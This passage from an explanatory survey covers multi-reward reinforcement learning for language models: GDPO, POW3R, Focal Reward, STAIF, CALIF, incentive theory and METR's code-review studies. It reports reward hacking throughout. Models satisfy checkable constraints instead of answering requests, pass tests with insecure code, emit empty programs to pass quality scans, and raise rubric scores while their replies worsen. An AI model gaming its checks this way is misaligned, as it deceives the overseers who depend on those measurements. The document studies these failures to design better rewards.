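| Before training | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Taste only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Checks only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
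| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| Dynamic penalty, without discarding groups | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| Dynamic penalty, full method | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

When trained on taste alone, the model wrote better but followed instructions worse, and its replies grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Training on checks alone made its writing worse and improved its results on only one of the two instruction tests. The fixed average avoided the worst results of either reward alone. The dynamic penalty beat the fixed average on all four tests, although training on checks alone still gave the best result on ComplexBench.

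The taste-only result on WritingBench is uncertain because the table gives 7.05, but the paper's text describes a rise from 6.14 to 6.35. Adding checks through a fixed average barely changed the writing score if 7.05 is right, but improved it by almost 0.8 if 6.35 is right, which would be much more surprising.

The dynamic penalty also beat the fixed average in 11 of 12 comparisons on three other models. The exception was ComplexBench with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the dynamic penalty scored 52.35% and the fixed average scored 53.91%.

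However, the team compared its method with only one weighting. In the library example, a modest change in weights makes A the winner instead of B, so a sum with more weight on checks might have closed some of the gap. Discarding uninformative groups also accounts for much of the improvement in writing. If the fixed-average model trained without that step, the fairer comparison on WritingBench is 7.34 with 7.13, a much smaller lead than in the headline figures. The advantage of about three points on IFEval doesn't depend on discarding groups.

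Human readers also preferred the dynamic penalty, but the size of the preference is unclear without the number of losses. They compared replies to 200 prompts and could declare a tie. The full method won 45.5% of comparisons with the taste-only model and 33.5% of those with the fixed average. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which is exactly 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. That calculation is fair only if all the remaining comparisons were ties.

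One of the paper's examples raises doubts about the strict pass-or-fail verdict. The paper justifies this verdict by arguing that, in creative writing, meeting only some of the requirements is as bad as meeting none. The example asks for a doctor's reply to a grateful patient, with an exact opening and closing sentence. The taste-only model wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening. The fixed-average model included both sentences but put formulaic text between them. The paper gives the first letter 3 points and the second 2, even though the first failed a requirement.

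## Training on several rewards at once

A criterion's influence on the model depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary among the replies to a prompt, because the training algorithm rescales rewards before using them. Checks and warmth can therefore have unequal influence even when a designer gives them equal weight. To correct for this, the designer can rescale each reward separately, adjust the weights during training, or train on different kinds of criteria in separate stages.

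### How GRPO changes the weights

The simplest approach adds the rewards and passes the total to GRPO. For the library's notices A, B, C and D, adding the share of checks passed to the warmth score gives totals of 1.5, 1.65, 1.5 and 0.45. GRPO subtracts the mean, 1.275, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.48, which gives advantages of 0.47, 0.78, 0.47 and −1.72. Training therefore reinforces C, which fails two checks, as strongly as A, which passes all four.

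The result also depends on the scale of each score. If readers rated warmth from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, A's advantage would fall to −0.34 and C's would rise to 1.03. Both weights would still be 1, but warmth would vary about eleven times as much as the checks, and training would discourage the only correct notice.

If every notice in a group passes the same number of checks, their scores differ only in warmth. Dividing by the spread of the scores then cancels the weight on warmth, so a weight of 0.1 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1.

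*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem of scale to GRPO's divisor, the standard deviation of the total rewards in a group of replies. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus their covariances, so one widely varying reward can supply most of it. In the paper's example with three rewards, one supplies about 91%. The divisor is the same for every reply in the group, so it can't change their order, but it changes how strongly that prompt affects the model compared with other prompts. A wide spread in one reward shrinks all the differences in the group, including useful ones in another reward.

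### GDPO: normalizing each reward first

NVIDIA's GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, changes the order of these steps:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the designer's weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divide by their standard deviation.

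The last step keeps the updates a similar size however many rewards there are. Without it, training sometimes failed to converge.

For the library, the first two steps give:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalize | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.47 | −1.72 |
| The same, with warmth scored from 0 to 10 | −0.34 | 0.80 | 1.03 | −1.48 |
| Normalize each reward, then add | 0.87 | 1.23 | 0.65 | −2.75 |

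The last row is the same whether readers score warmth out of 1 or out of 10. A also moves ahead of C, because the check scores happen to vary slightly less than the warmth scores (0.28 against 0.32) and dividing by the spread therefore enlarges them more. Within this group, GDPO gives the same ranking as a weighted sum with 53% on checks and 47% on warmth. The extra weight on checks does not reflect a higher priority for facts. If warmth had varied less than the checks, C would have come out ahead.

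The change is also smaller than it appears in the table. If these four notices were the whole batch, the third step would reduce the advantages to 0.55, 0.77, 0.40 and −1.72. These would be close to the ordinary GRPO values, except that A and C would no longer tie.

GDPO does not separate every tie either. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three replies score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. All the totals are 1, so GRPO learns nothing, and Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. It does for each reward separately, but with equal weights the two advantages for each reply sum to zero.

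### How GDPO performed

Liu and colleagues first trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls (from −3 to 3) and one for correct format (0 or 1). Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

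They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller model's accuracy was 29.3%, but its format score fell to 0%. A likely reason is that differences in correctness can be six times as large as differences in format. Without the division, the format signal stays small even in groups where correctness is tied, where division would scale it up to full size.

In mathematics, replies earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult American school competition. Before training, between 71% and 92% of replies exceeded the length limit.

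| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but all three models were still less accurate than before training. On the four other mathematics tests, GDPO always produced fewer overlong replies. With the smallest model, it was also more accurate on all four. With the two larger models, GRPO was more accurate in four of eight comparisons and GDPO in three.

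Other teams' results are mixed. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. GRPO and GDPO differed by less than 0.2 points on average for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports four attempts at GDPO, none of which beat a single gated reward. It attributes the first failure, with five rewards, to dilution, since normalizing every reward gives minor ones as much influence as correctness. Two of the other attempts had technical failures, so these results are weak evidence against GDPO, but dilution is a real risk when all the weights are equal.

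An image-generation experiment comes closest to combining checks with taste. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used one reward for following a checklist drawn from the prompt and another that predicts which image people would prefer. Training on either reward alone lowered the other score. Training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%.

GDPO needs no extra grading and little extra computation, so it is worth trying whenever rewards have very different ranges. It helps less when they already vary by similar amounts.

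### What dividing by spread does to a rare failure

Suppose 15 of 16 notices pass a yes-or-no check. The standard deviation is about 0.24, so GDPO gives the failing notice an advantage of −3.87 on that check and each of the others +0.26. If half had passed, the advantages would have been +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. A criterion that nearly every reply meets can therefore outweigh everything else for the one reply that fails it. This is useful if the failure is dangerous, but harmful if it is trivial or the checker made a mistake.

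Assigning different weights to the rewards may not correct this. In the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME replies by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They conclude that a model optimizes the easier reward first, almost regardless of the weights.

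Results improved when the reward gave a reply credit for being short only if its answer was correct. On AIME, this change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, which was above its starting point, although 12.3% of replies were now too long. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, about what GDPO had achieved with the original reward. In this experiment, improving the reward helped at least as much as improving the normalization.

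### When a violation must not be outweighed

GDPO still adds its normalized scores, so success on one can make up for failure on another. In the library example, B and C both have positive advantages although both fail checks. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* that making up for a safety failure in this way is unacceptable. They trained a model to act as a caregiver for simulated dementia patients. Violations included endorsing something unsafe and coercing a patient who then became more upset.

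Their solution is to apply a veto after normalization. If a judge finds a violation, the whole dialogue gets an advantage of −16, whatever its other scores. Unlike a gate on the reward, this veto still discourages the replies when every reply in a group fails, though it doesn't show the model what to do instead.

| Training | Care quality, 0 to 1 | Dialogues with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
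| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The full method adds rewards for each turn of the conversation and replaces normalized scores with ranks from −1 to 1. Ranks limit the effect of a rare failure, so the only notice of 16 to fail would get −1 instead of −3.87. But ranks also discard the size of a difference, so a notice with one wrong fact could rank just one place above a notice with three.

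These figures come from a language model judging conversations with a simulator, so they don't establish how safe the trained model would be with patients. Still, the veto accounts for most of the fall in violations after GDPO, and it lowers quality only slightly when added alone. It suits a few serious faults that the judge can identify reliably.

### POW3R: favouring criteria that separate the replies

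Another problem with rubrics is that many criteria don't distinguish between replies. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured this at Scale AI with two untrained models and 1,300 prompts. Depending on the model and dataset, 17–26% of the criteria were met by every reply and another 20–33% by none. Together, these criteria held 45–51% of the weight. The weights people assigned were almost unrelated to how much replies differed on a criterion.

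Their method, POW3R, multiplies each human weight by a factor:

factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (criterion's spread / average spread in its category)

The factor stays between 0.67 and 1.5 and changes gradually between passes through the data. POW3R then rescales the weights so that each category, such as truthfulness or writing style, keeps its share of the reward. Testing still uses the original human weights, so the definition of a good reply doesn't change.

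POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons with other rewards and the untrained model. Its test scores were 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than those of its closest competitor, which also gave each category an equal share but kept the weights within each category fixed. The paper reports that POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps, but that range compares it with whichever of two competitors was slower to reach each score. Compared with the faster one, the range is 2 to 3.5 times. The team measured progress only about every 83 steps.

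Later papers also found modest gains. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than GRPO. *RuACT* (2026), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, tested a simplified version and found average gains of 0.2 and 0.8 points for two model sizes.

*RuACT* also explains why reweighting can't do more. A criterion that all replies pass, or all fail, adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it. Moving its weight to the other criteria in proportion to their existing weights only scales up the differences between rewards, which GRPO's division reverses. So although Tyagi and colleagues found half of the weight on such criteria, that doesn't mean half of the learning is lost. POW3R helps only when it changes the relative weights of criteria that some replies pass and others fail.

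*RuACT* changed how it used criteria that didn't distinguish between replies. When no reply met a criterion, it added that criterion to the prompt as a reminder, then trained the model to behave similarly without it. In a test, adding the reminder raised the pass rate from 1% to 91%. When every reply met a criterion, a language model split it into finer ones. With the larger model, *RuACT* averaged 59.1 on four benchmarks, compared with 56.5 for GRPO.

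The second approach matters particularly for taste. POW3R hardly improved writing style, because the untrained model already passed most of the style criteria. If all the library's notices pass "reads warmly", changing that criterion's weight won't make them warmer, but scoring warmth on a finer scale or comparing notices directly might.

### Focal Reward: favouring criteria with room to improve

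Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, a May 2026 paper from Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, use the remaining room for improvement instead of spread. For each group, they estimate how fully its better replies satisfy a criterion, as a number P from 0 to 1. Leaving out a small constant, the new weight is

new weight = old weight × (1 − P)²

followed by rescaling to keep the total weight the same. A criterion at 0.5 gets 25 times the multiplier of one at 0.9, a much stronger adjustment than POW3R allows.

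Across three models, Focal Reward averaged 1.4 to 2.5 points higher on six benchmarks than the best fixed weights. Compared with fixed weights, it raised pass rates by 5 to 10 points on criteria that were hard for the untrained model and changed them by less than one point on easy criteria. Replies were also 17% to 32% shorter. Calculating the weights added only 36 milliseconds to a training step that took minutes. The advantage disappeared when the team calculated the new weights once and then froze them, so the weights have to keep changing as the model improves.

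Two stricter rules, a veto and a rule based on the lowest score, did worse on average than fixed weights for all three models. A veto that works for dangerous advice may therefore be too strict for ordinary writing.

GDPO, POW3R and Focal Reward can treat the same criterion in opposite ways. If 15 of 16 replies pass, GDPO magnifies the one failure, while POW3R lowers the criterion's weight and Focal Reward cuts it to almost zero. Focal Reward gives the most weight to criteria that the model rarely meets, but *CompoWorld* (2026), which uses a similar weighting, points out that the signal is still zero if every reply fails. If the model rarely meets a criterion because its wording is unclear or its judge is unreliable, extra weight amplifies noise. The method is worth using with a long rubric of tested criteria. The library has only four checks and a warmth score, so it could inspect the scores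 and adjust the weights by hand.

### STAIF: training taste and checks in separate stages

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) trains the model first on soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, and then on hard ones, such as valid formatting, instead of combining the two kinds of reward.

The first stage uses a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of good replies relative to bad ones without a separate reward model. Each prompt has one good reply and three bad ones. A language model writes the bad ones by answering versions of the prompt with half the soft constraints missing, all of them missing, or all of them reversed. The second stage uses GRPO, and the reward is the share of hard constraints that the reply meets, as measured by automatic checks.

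The most informative comparison is with a model that went through both types of training but used all the constraints in each. The table gives the share of prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint in two tests of following instructions:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only, all constraints | 79.1% | 36.9% |
| GRPO only, all constraints | 81.6% | 41.3% |
| Both, all constraints in each | 84.5% | 41.1% |
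| STAIF | 87.0% | 44.2% |

Sorting the constraints added 2.5 and 3.1 points on the two tests, but each result comes from a single run, and both tests measure mostly checkable requirements. Scores for general conversation rose from 7.4 to 7.5 out of 10 for this model and from 6.3 to 7.1 for another. These scores compare the original models with the finished ones, so they can't show whether the second stage undid some of what the models learned about tone in the first.

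Separate stages make sense when the evidence about taste is example pairs and the checks are programs, since each stage can then use its own data. The library also doesn't have to decide how to weigh warmth against facts. But the second stage doesn't reward warmth, so the library would need to compare notices from before and after it to see whether warmth was lost, and might have to keep some preference training in the second stage.

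## When only the checkable part is rewarded

Training on only part of what people want can make the rest worse than it was before. Economists explained why in the 1990s, in work on how to pay people. A designer who has separated the criteria may still want to reward only the checkable ones, because programs grade faster and more consistently than readers. The second stage of STAIF does this deliberately, after a first stage that covers tone.

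### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that these opponents could be right to prefer a fixed salary, even if the test measures basic skills well.

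Their proof uses a contractor who is remodelling a house. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and care over details, which the owner can't. It makes three main assumptions:

- An hour of work costs the contractor the same whichever task it goes to.
- The contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as the owner asks.
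- The job is worthless to the owner if the contractor takes no care at all.

Suppose the owner offers a bonus for finishing on time. Every hour the contractor moves from care to speed raises the contractor's pay without adding any work, so the contractor takes no care and the job is worthless. With a fixed wage, the owner can ask for a sensible split between speed and care and get it, so the best bonus is zero.

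The advice changes if doing one task makes the other easier. For example, if teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-level thinking, rewarding the first would encourage both.

Training strengthens whatever habits raise the reward, so it affects a language model much as pay affects a worker. The assumptions only partly fit the library's case. The library's model can already write reasonable notices before reinforcement learning, much as the contractor works without a bonus. In an 80-word notice, words used for one purpose leave less room for another, but a well-chosen sentence can be both accurate and welcoming. A cold notice is also still useful if it gives the right date.

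Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs by how easy the work is to measure. One worker gets the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and another gets the rest. The library could likewise have a program insert the opening date and leave the model to write everything else, so that it wouldn't need to reward the date.

### An effort budget for the library

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training. They assume that a model has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. It divides the effort according to effective weights:

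effective weight = g × reward weight + (1 − g) × true value

The true value is what the quality is worth to the designer. The reward weight is zero for anything the reward leaves out. The number g, between 0 and 1, measures how much the model's behaviour follows the reward instead of the designer's real aims.

Suppose the library's model has 100 units of effort to divide between facts and warmth, and its quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The library values facts and warmth equally, at 1 each, but rewards only facts, with a weight of 1. The model divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights. If g is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for facts and 0.5 for warmth, so the model spends 80 units on facts and 20 on warmth.

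| g | Effort on facts | Effort on warmth | Quality of facts | Warmth | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 4 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 19 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |

The facts improve in every row, so a library that looked only at its checks would see steady progress. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising facts by 0.2 and lowering warmth by 2.0. The loss also depends on how the library values the combination. If the two qualities add up, moderate pressure (g = 0.5) lowers the total by about 5%. If a notice needs both, as in the contractor example, the product is a better measure, and the same pressure lowers it by 20%.

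Wang and Huang also state that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true value. This doesn't follow when the budget is fixed. If the library halved the reward weight on facts in the second row, facts would still get 69 units, above the ideal 50, because warmth would still have a lower effective weight. Lowering the weight on the checks reduces the distortion, but only a weight of zero removes it.

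The fixed budget is the most questionable assumption. Training can make a model better at two things at once, and nobody has a unit for measuring a model's effort.

### Where an incomplete reward leads

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models where optimizing an incomplete score leads. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world. More of each is better, but all of them draw on a shared, limited resource. A machine keeps increasing a proxy score, which depends on only some of these attributes, until the score can go no higher.

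Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. The process would therefore not have settled yet.

This may not harm the person, since the minimum may be acceptable. Under a second theorem, harm is certain if two conditions hold. Roughly, the first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and the second is that a missing attribute can fall low enough. The first condition typically holds when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Trading one attribute for another can then be worthwhile at first but harmful later.

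The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only two of these in the proxy. The total value rises at first, then falls, and eventually drops below its starting level whichever two they choose.

Designers need to know how bad the worst result can be when the reward omits a criterion. If it omits warmth, the worst result may be a flat notice, but if it omits whether the reply answers the request, the worst result is useless.

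Real training seldom runs to the limit, because developers penalize drift from the starting model and stop after a set number of steps. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of change better than it predicts the final score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding the missing attributes constant or regularly revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. The first is hard to do when nobody has listed the missing attributes.

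### Instruction following: keywords instead of answers

RLMR's checks-only model, which wrote worse after training than before, fits this theory. Research on instruction following shows the effect in more detail.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took ordinary requests and added constraints that a short program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. They trained models with GRPO and rewarded replies only for meeting the constraints. To test whether the models could follow new kinds of constraint, they built IFBench, which has 58 kinds that don't appear in the training data.

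The team noticed that the trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the request. In one prompt, the request was to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and the constraints were at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold instead of working out the price. When GPT-4.1 judged how well replies answered the requests with the constraints removed, the model from before this training scored higher.

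As a remedy, the team added a score from a general reward model. If V is the reward from the checks, the final reward is:

| Reply | Final reward |
|---|---|
| V above 0, reward model's score above 7 | V + 1 |
| V above 0, reward model's score 7 or less | V − 0.5 |
| V of 0 or less | V |

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. A good answer gets 1.5 more than a poor one, which equals one and a half constraints if each constraint counts as 1. If the library used this rule with a threshold of 0.6 for warmth, B would get 4 and A 3.5, so warmth could still make up for a missing fact. A high score from the reward model can't help a reply that meets no constraints, and scores far above 7 add no further reward, so there is less to gain from exploiting the reward model.

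The table shows results for Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. IFEval is an older test whose constraints do appear in the training data, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge general replies.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

When trained on checks alone, the model lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score, while its results on mathematics and general knowledge changed by at most 2.3 points. Adding the reward model recovered most of that loss, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. Some of that difference may come from the training setup, since the run with the reward model sampled 8 replies per prompt instead of the usual 16 and stopped after 1,100 steps, while a typical run lasted about 2,000.

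### The same pattern in released models

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, looked for this problem in frontier models. They gave each model IFBench requests with and without the constraints, and three strong language models rated how well the replies answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10. All the models in this comparison scored well without the constraints. Quality fell when the constraints were included, and it fell most for the models that met the most constraints.

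DeepSeek V4 Pro is an extreme example. It answered a plain request with a full explanation and scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges gave that reply 2.00, but it got full marks from the checking program.

Comparing different companies' models can't show that training on checks caused the decline. The OLMo 3 family offers better evidence because its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version met more constraints but answered the request less well. The reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so the checks may not be the only cause.

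Yoon and colleagues then ran controlled experiments on five model settings: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3. They also tested their own method, CALIF. These are the averages on IFBench:

| Training | Constraints met, out of 100 | Quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checks only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because the judge rated each reply as an answer to the request without its constraint, and a recipe that never repeats a word can hardly be good. But checks-only training also lowered quality by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training. The constraints themselves can't explain that decline, because those replies didn't pass any new checks.

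### CALIF's likelihood band

CALIF comes from a formula for the probability of a reply y, given a request x and constraints c. Bayes' rule says that

p(y | x, c) is proportional to p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the reply meets the constraints, which the checks measure. The second is the probability of the reply given only the request, which checks-only training ignores. For example, a bare list of numbers is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation, so its second factor is very small.

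Yoon and colleagues tried rewarding that likelihood directly as a fix. They estimated it as the average log probability per token under the model from before training, and added a bonus that grew with this average for any reply that met at least one constraint. The model learned to repeat itself, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. Average length more than tripled, and quality fell below what rewarding the checks alone had produced.

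CALIF therefore rewards likelihood only within a band. Before training begins, the starting model writes two replies to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. CALIF measures how likely each would be as a reply to the request alone. The reply written with constraints normally sets the lower bound, and the reply written without them sets the upper bound. The reward is then:

| Likelihood of the new reply | Reward |
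|---|---|
| Below the band | Share of constraints met |
| Within the band | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if that share is above zero |
| Above the band | 0 |

The lower bound encourages replies that fit the request at least as well as the starting model's did. The upper bound removes the incentive to become ever more predictable. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, CALIF gives no bonus and keeps only the upper bound.

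GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which enlarges even a small bonus of 0.1 when every reply in the group meets the same share of constraints. This may be why quality held up at every bonus size the team tried, from 0.001 to 1.

Results for the smallest model show what each part does. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a more predictable reply.

| Training, Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints met | Quality | Log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
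|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

CALIF gives up much of the gain from checks-only training, averaging 7.7 points across the five settings instead of 18.0 and keeping only about a third of the gain for this model. That could be a bad tradeoff if another program reads the replies and rejects any with the wrong format. CALIF looks better for text that people read. On three other tests, whose rubrics cover both constraints and content, it beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while checks-only training did so in 14.

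A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model also protected quality, but it sacrificed more of the improvement in meeting constraints. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty until the small model's quality returned to 3.98, the model met 23.00% of constraints, barely more than the 22.22% it met before training. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage has the same drawback, since weakening the incentive protects the unmeasured task but gives up most of the gain on the measured one.

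CALIF needs no judge of quality, which saves computation, but likelihood only measures resemblance to what the starting model would write. It could keep the library's notices from getting colder, but it might not make them warmer. A language model judge can also reward improvement, if the designer trusts it. In two of the five settings, the team replaced the band with a bonus for replies that a larger model rated above average. Quality scores were somewhat higher than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but scores for meeting constraints were two or three points lower. The training judge used the same instructions as the final judge, which favours the bonus method in the quality comparison.

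### Code that passes its tests

Tests provide a ready-made way to check code, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often code that passes the tests would also satisfy the maintainers.

METR recruited four active maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 changes written by five AI models for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in such projects. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change, and they decided whether they would merge it (accept it into the project).

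Maintainers sometimes disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%.

After this adjustment, the automatic grader's scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

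Taste explains only part of the gap. Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's standards, but others were for breaking other code or not solving the problem, which the tests should have caught.

METR stresses that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic tools and might have recognized some of the human changes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the measured gap may be out of date. Because the study concerns grading, it can't show whether training on tests made the models neglect everything else.

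An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, looked more closely at what tests miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or typing problems. These faults were about as common in the attempts that failed the tests, so passing did little to predict the quality of the rest of the work. The staff estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average.

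Since then, tests alone have become less useful for comparing the best models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, and that OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February because models had increasingly seen its problems in training. Developers have begun to use the maintainer's decision as the standard instead. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Kadam lists FrontierCode among the benchmarks that dominate model releases in 2026.

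### Rewarding only code quality

Rewarding quality alone, without tests, can fail just as badly. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used programs that scan code for security weaknesses or for faults that make it hard to maintain, such as missing type information. In early experiments, they rewarded the model only for code that passed the scan. The model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which have no faults to find.

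They then compared three rewards: the share of tests passed, a clean scan, and a weighted average of the two. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks. SafeSQL tests whether database code is safe from attackers who type commands into a form, and APPS+ tests whether solutions to programming problems are easy to maintain.

| Reward | SafeSQL: works | Secure | Both | APPS+: works | Maintainable | Both |
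|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and quality | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training on tests alone reduced the share of secure programs on SafeSQL from 88.2% to 5.9%, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict. The same kind of training hardly changed maintainability on APPS+, so an unrewarded quality doesn't always decline sharply. One possible reason is that insecure shortcuts make database tasks easier, while leaving out type information does little to help a program pass its tests.

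Quality-only training did less harm here than in the early experiments, at least for this model. For the smallest, 0.5-billion-parameter model, the share of working programs on APPS+ fell from 19.7% to 4.4%, while 99.8% passed the scan. The combined reward produced the most programs that were both working and clean for every model size and set of tasks.

The "quality" in this experiment is a checkable criterion, and the same scanning program supplied both the reward and the final score. Maintainers might still dislike code that passes. Kadam tested a related method, in which a model revises its code in response to such a scan. The method reduced the number of reported faults, but a language model judge rated the code lower for every model. Few researchers would have noticed the lower ratings, since only 70 of the 628 studies of code quality that Kadam reviewed measured any quality other than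 the one they were trying to improve.

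## How models game a rubric

In several experiments from 2026, models trained on rubrics earned higher rubric scores while their replies got worse. The experiments show three ways rubrics fail: verifiers credit content that isn't in the reply, rubrics leave out things that matter, and weighted sums let a model raise its score by meeting easy criteria. Shan and Shao give transparency as one of the main reasons to train on rubrics. Itemizing the reward might also seem to make it harder to game than a single preference score, because the model has to satisfy many stated criteria instead of one judge's overall impression. These experiments can't show whether it is, because none of them trained a comparison model on a single score.

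### Measuring undeserved credit

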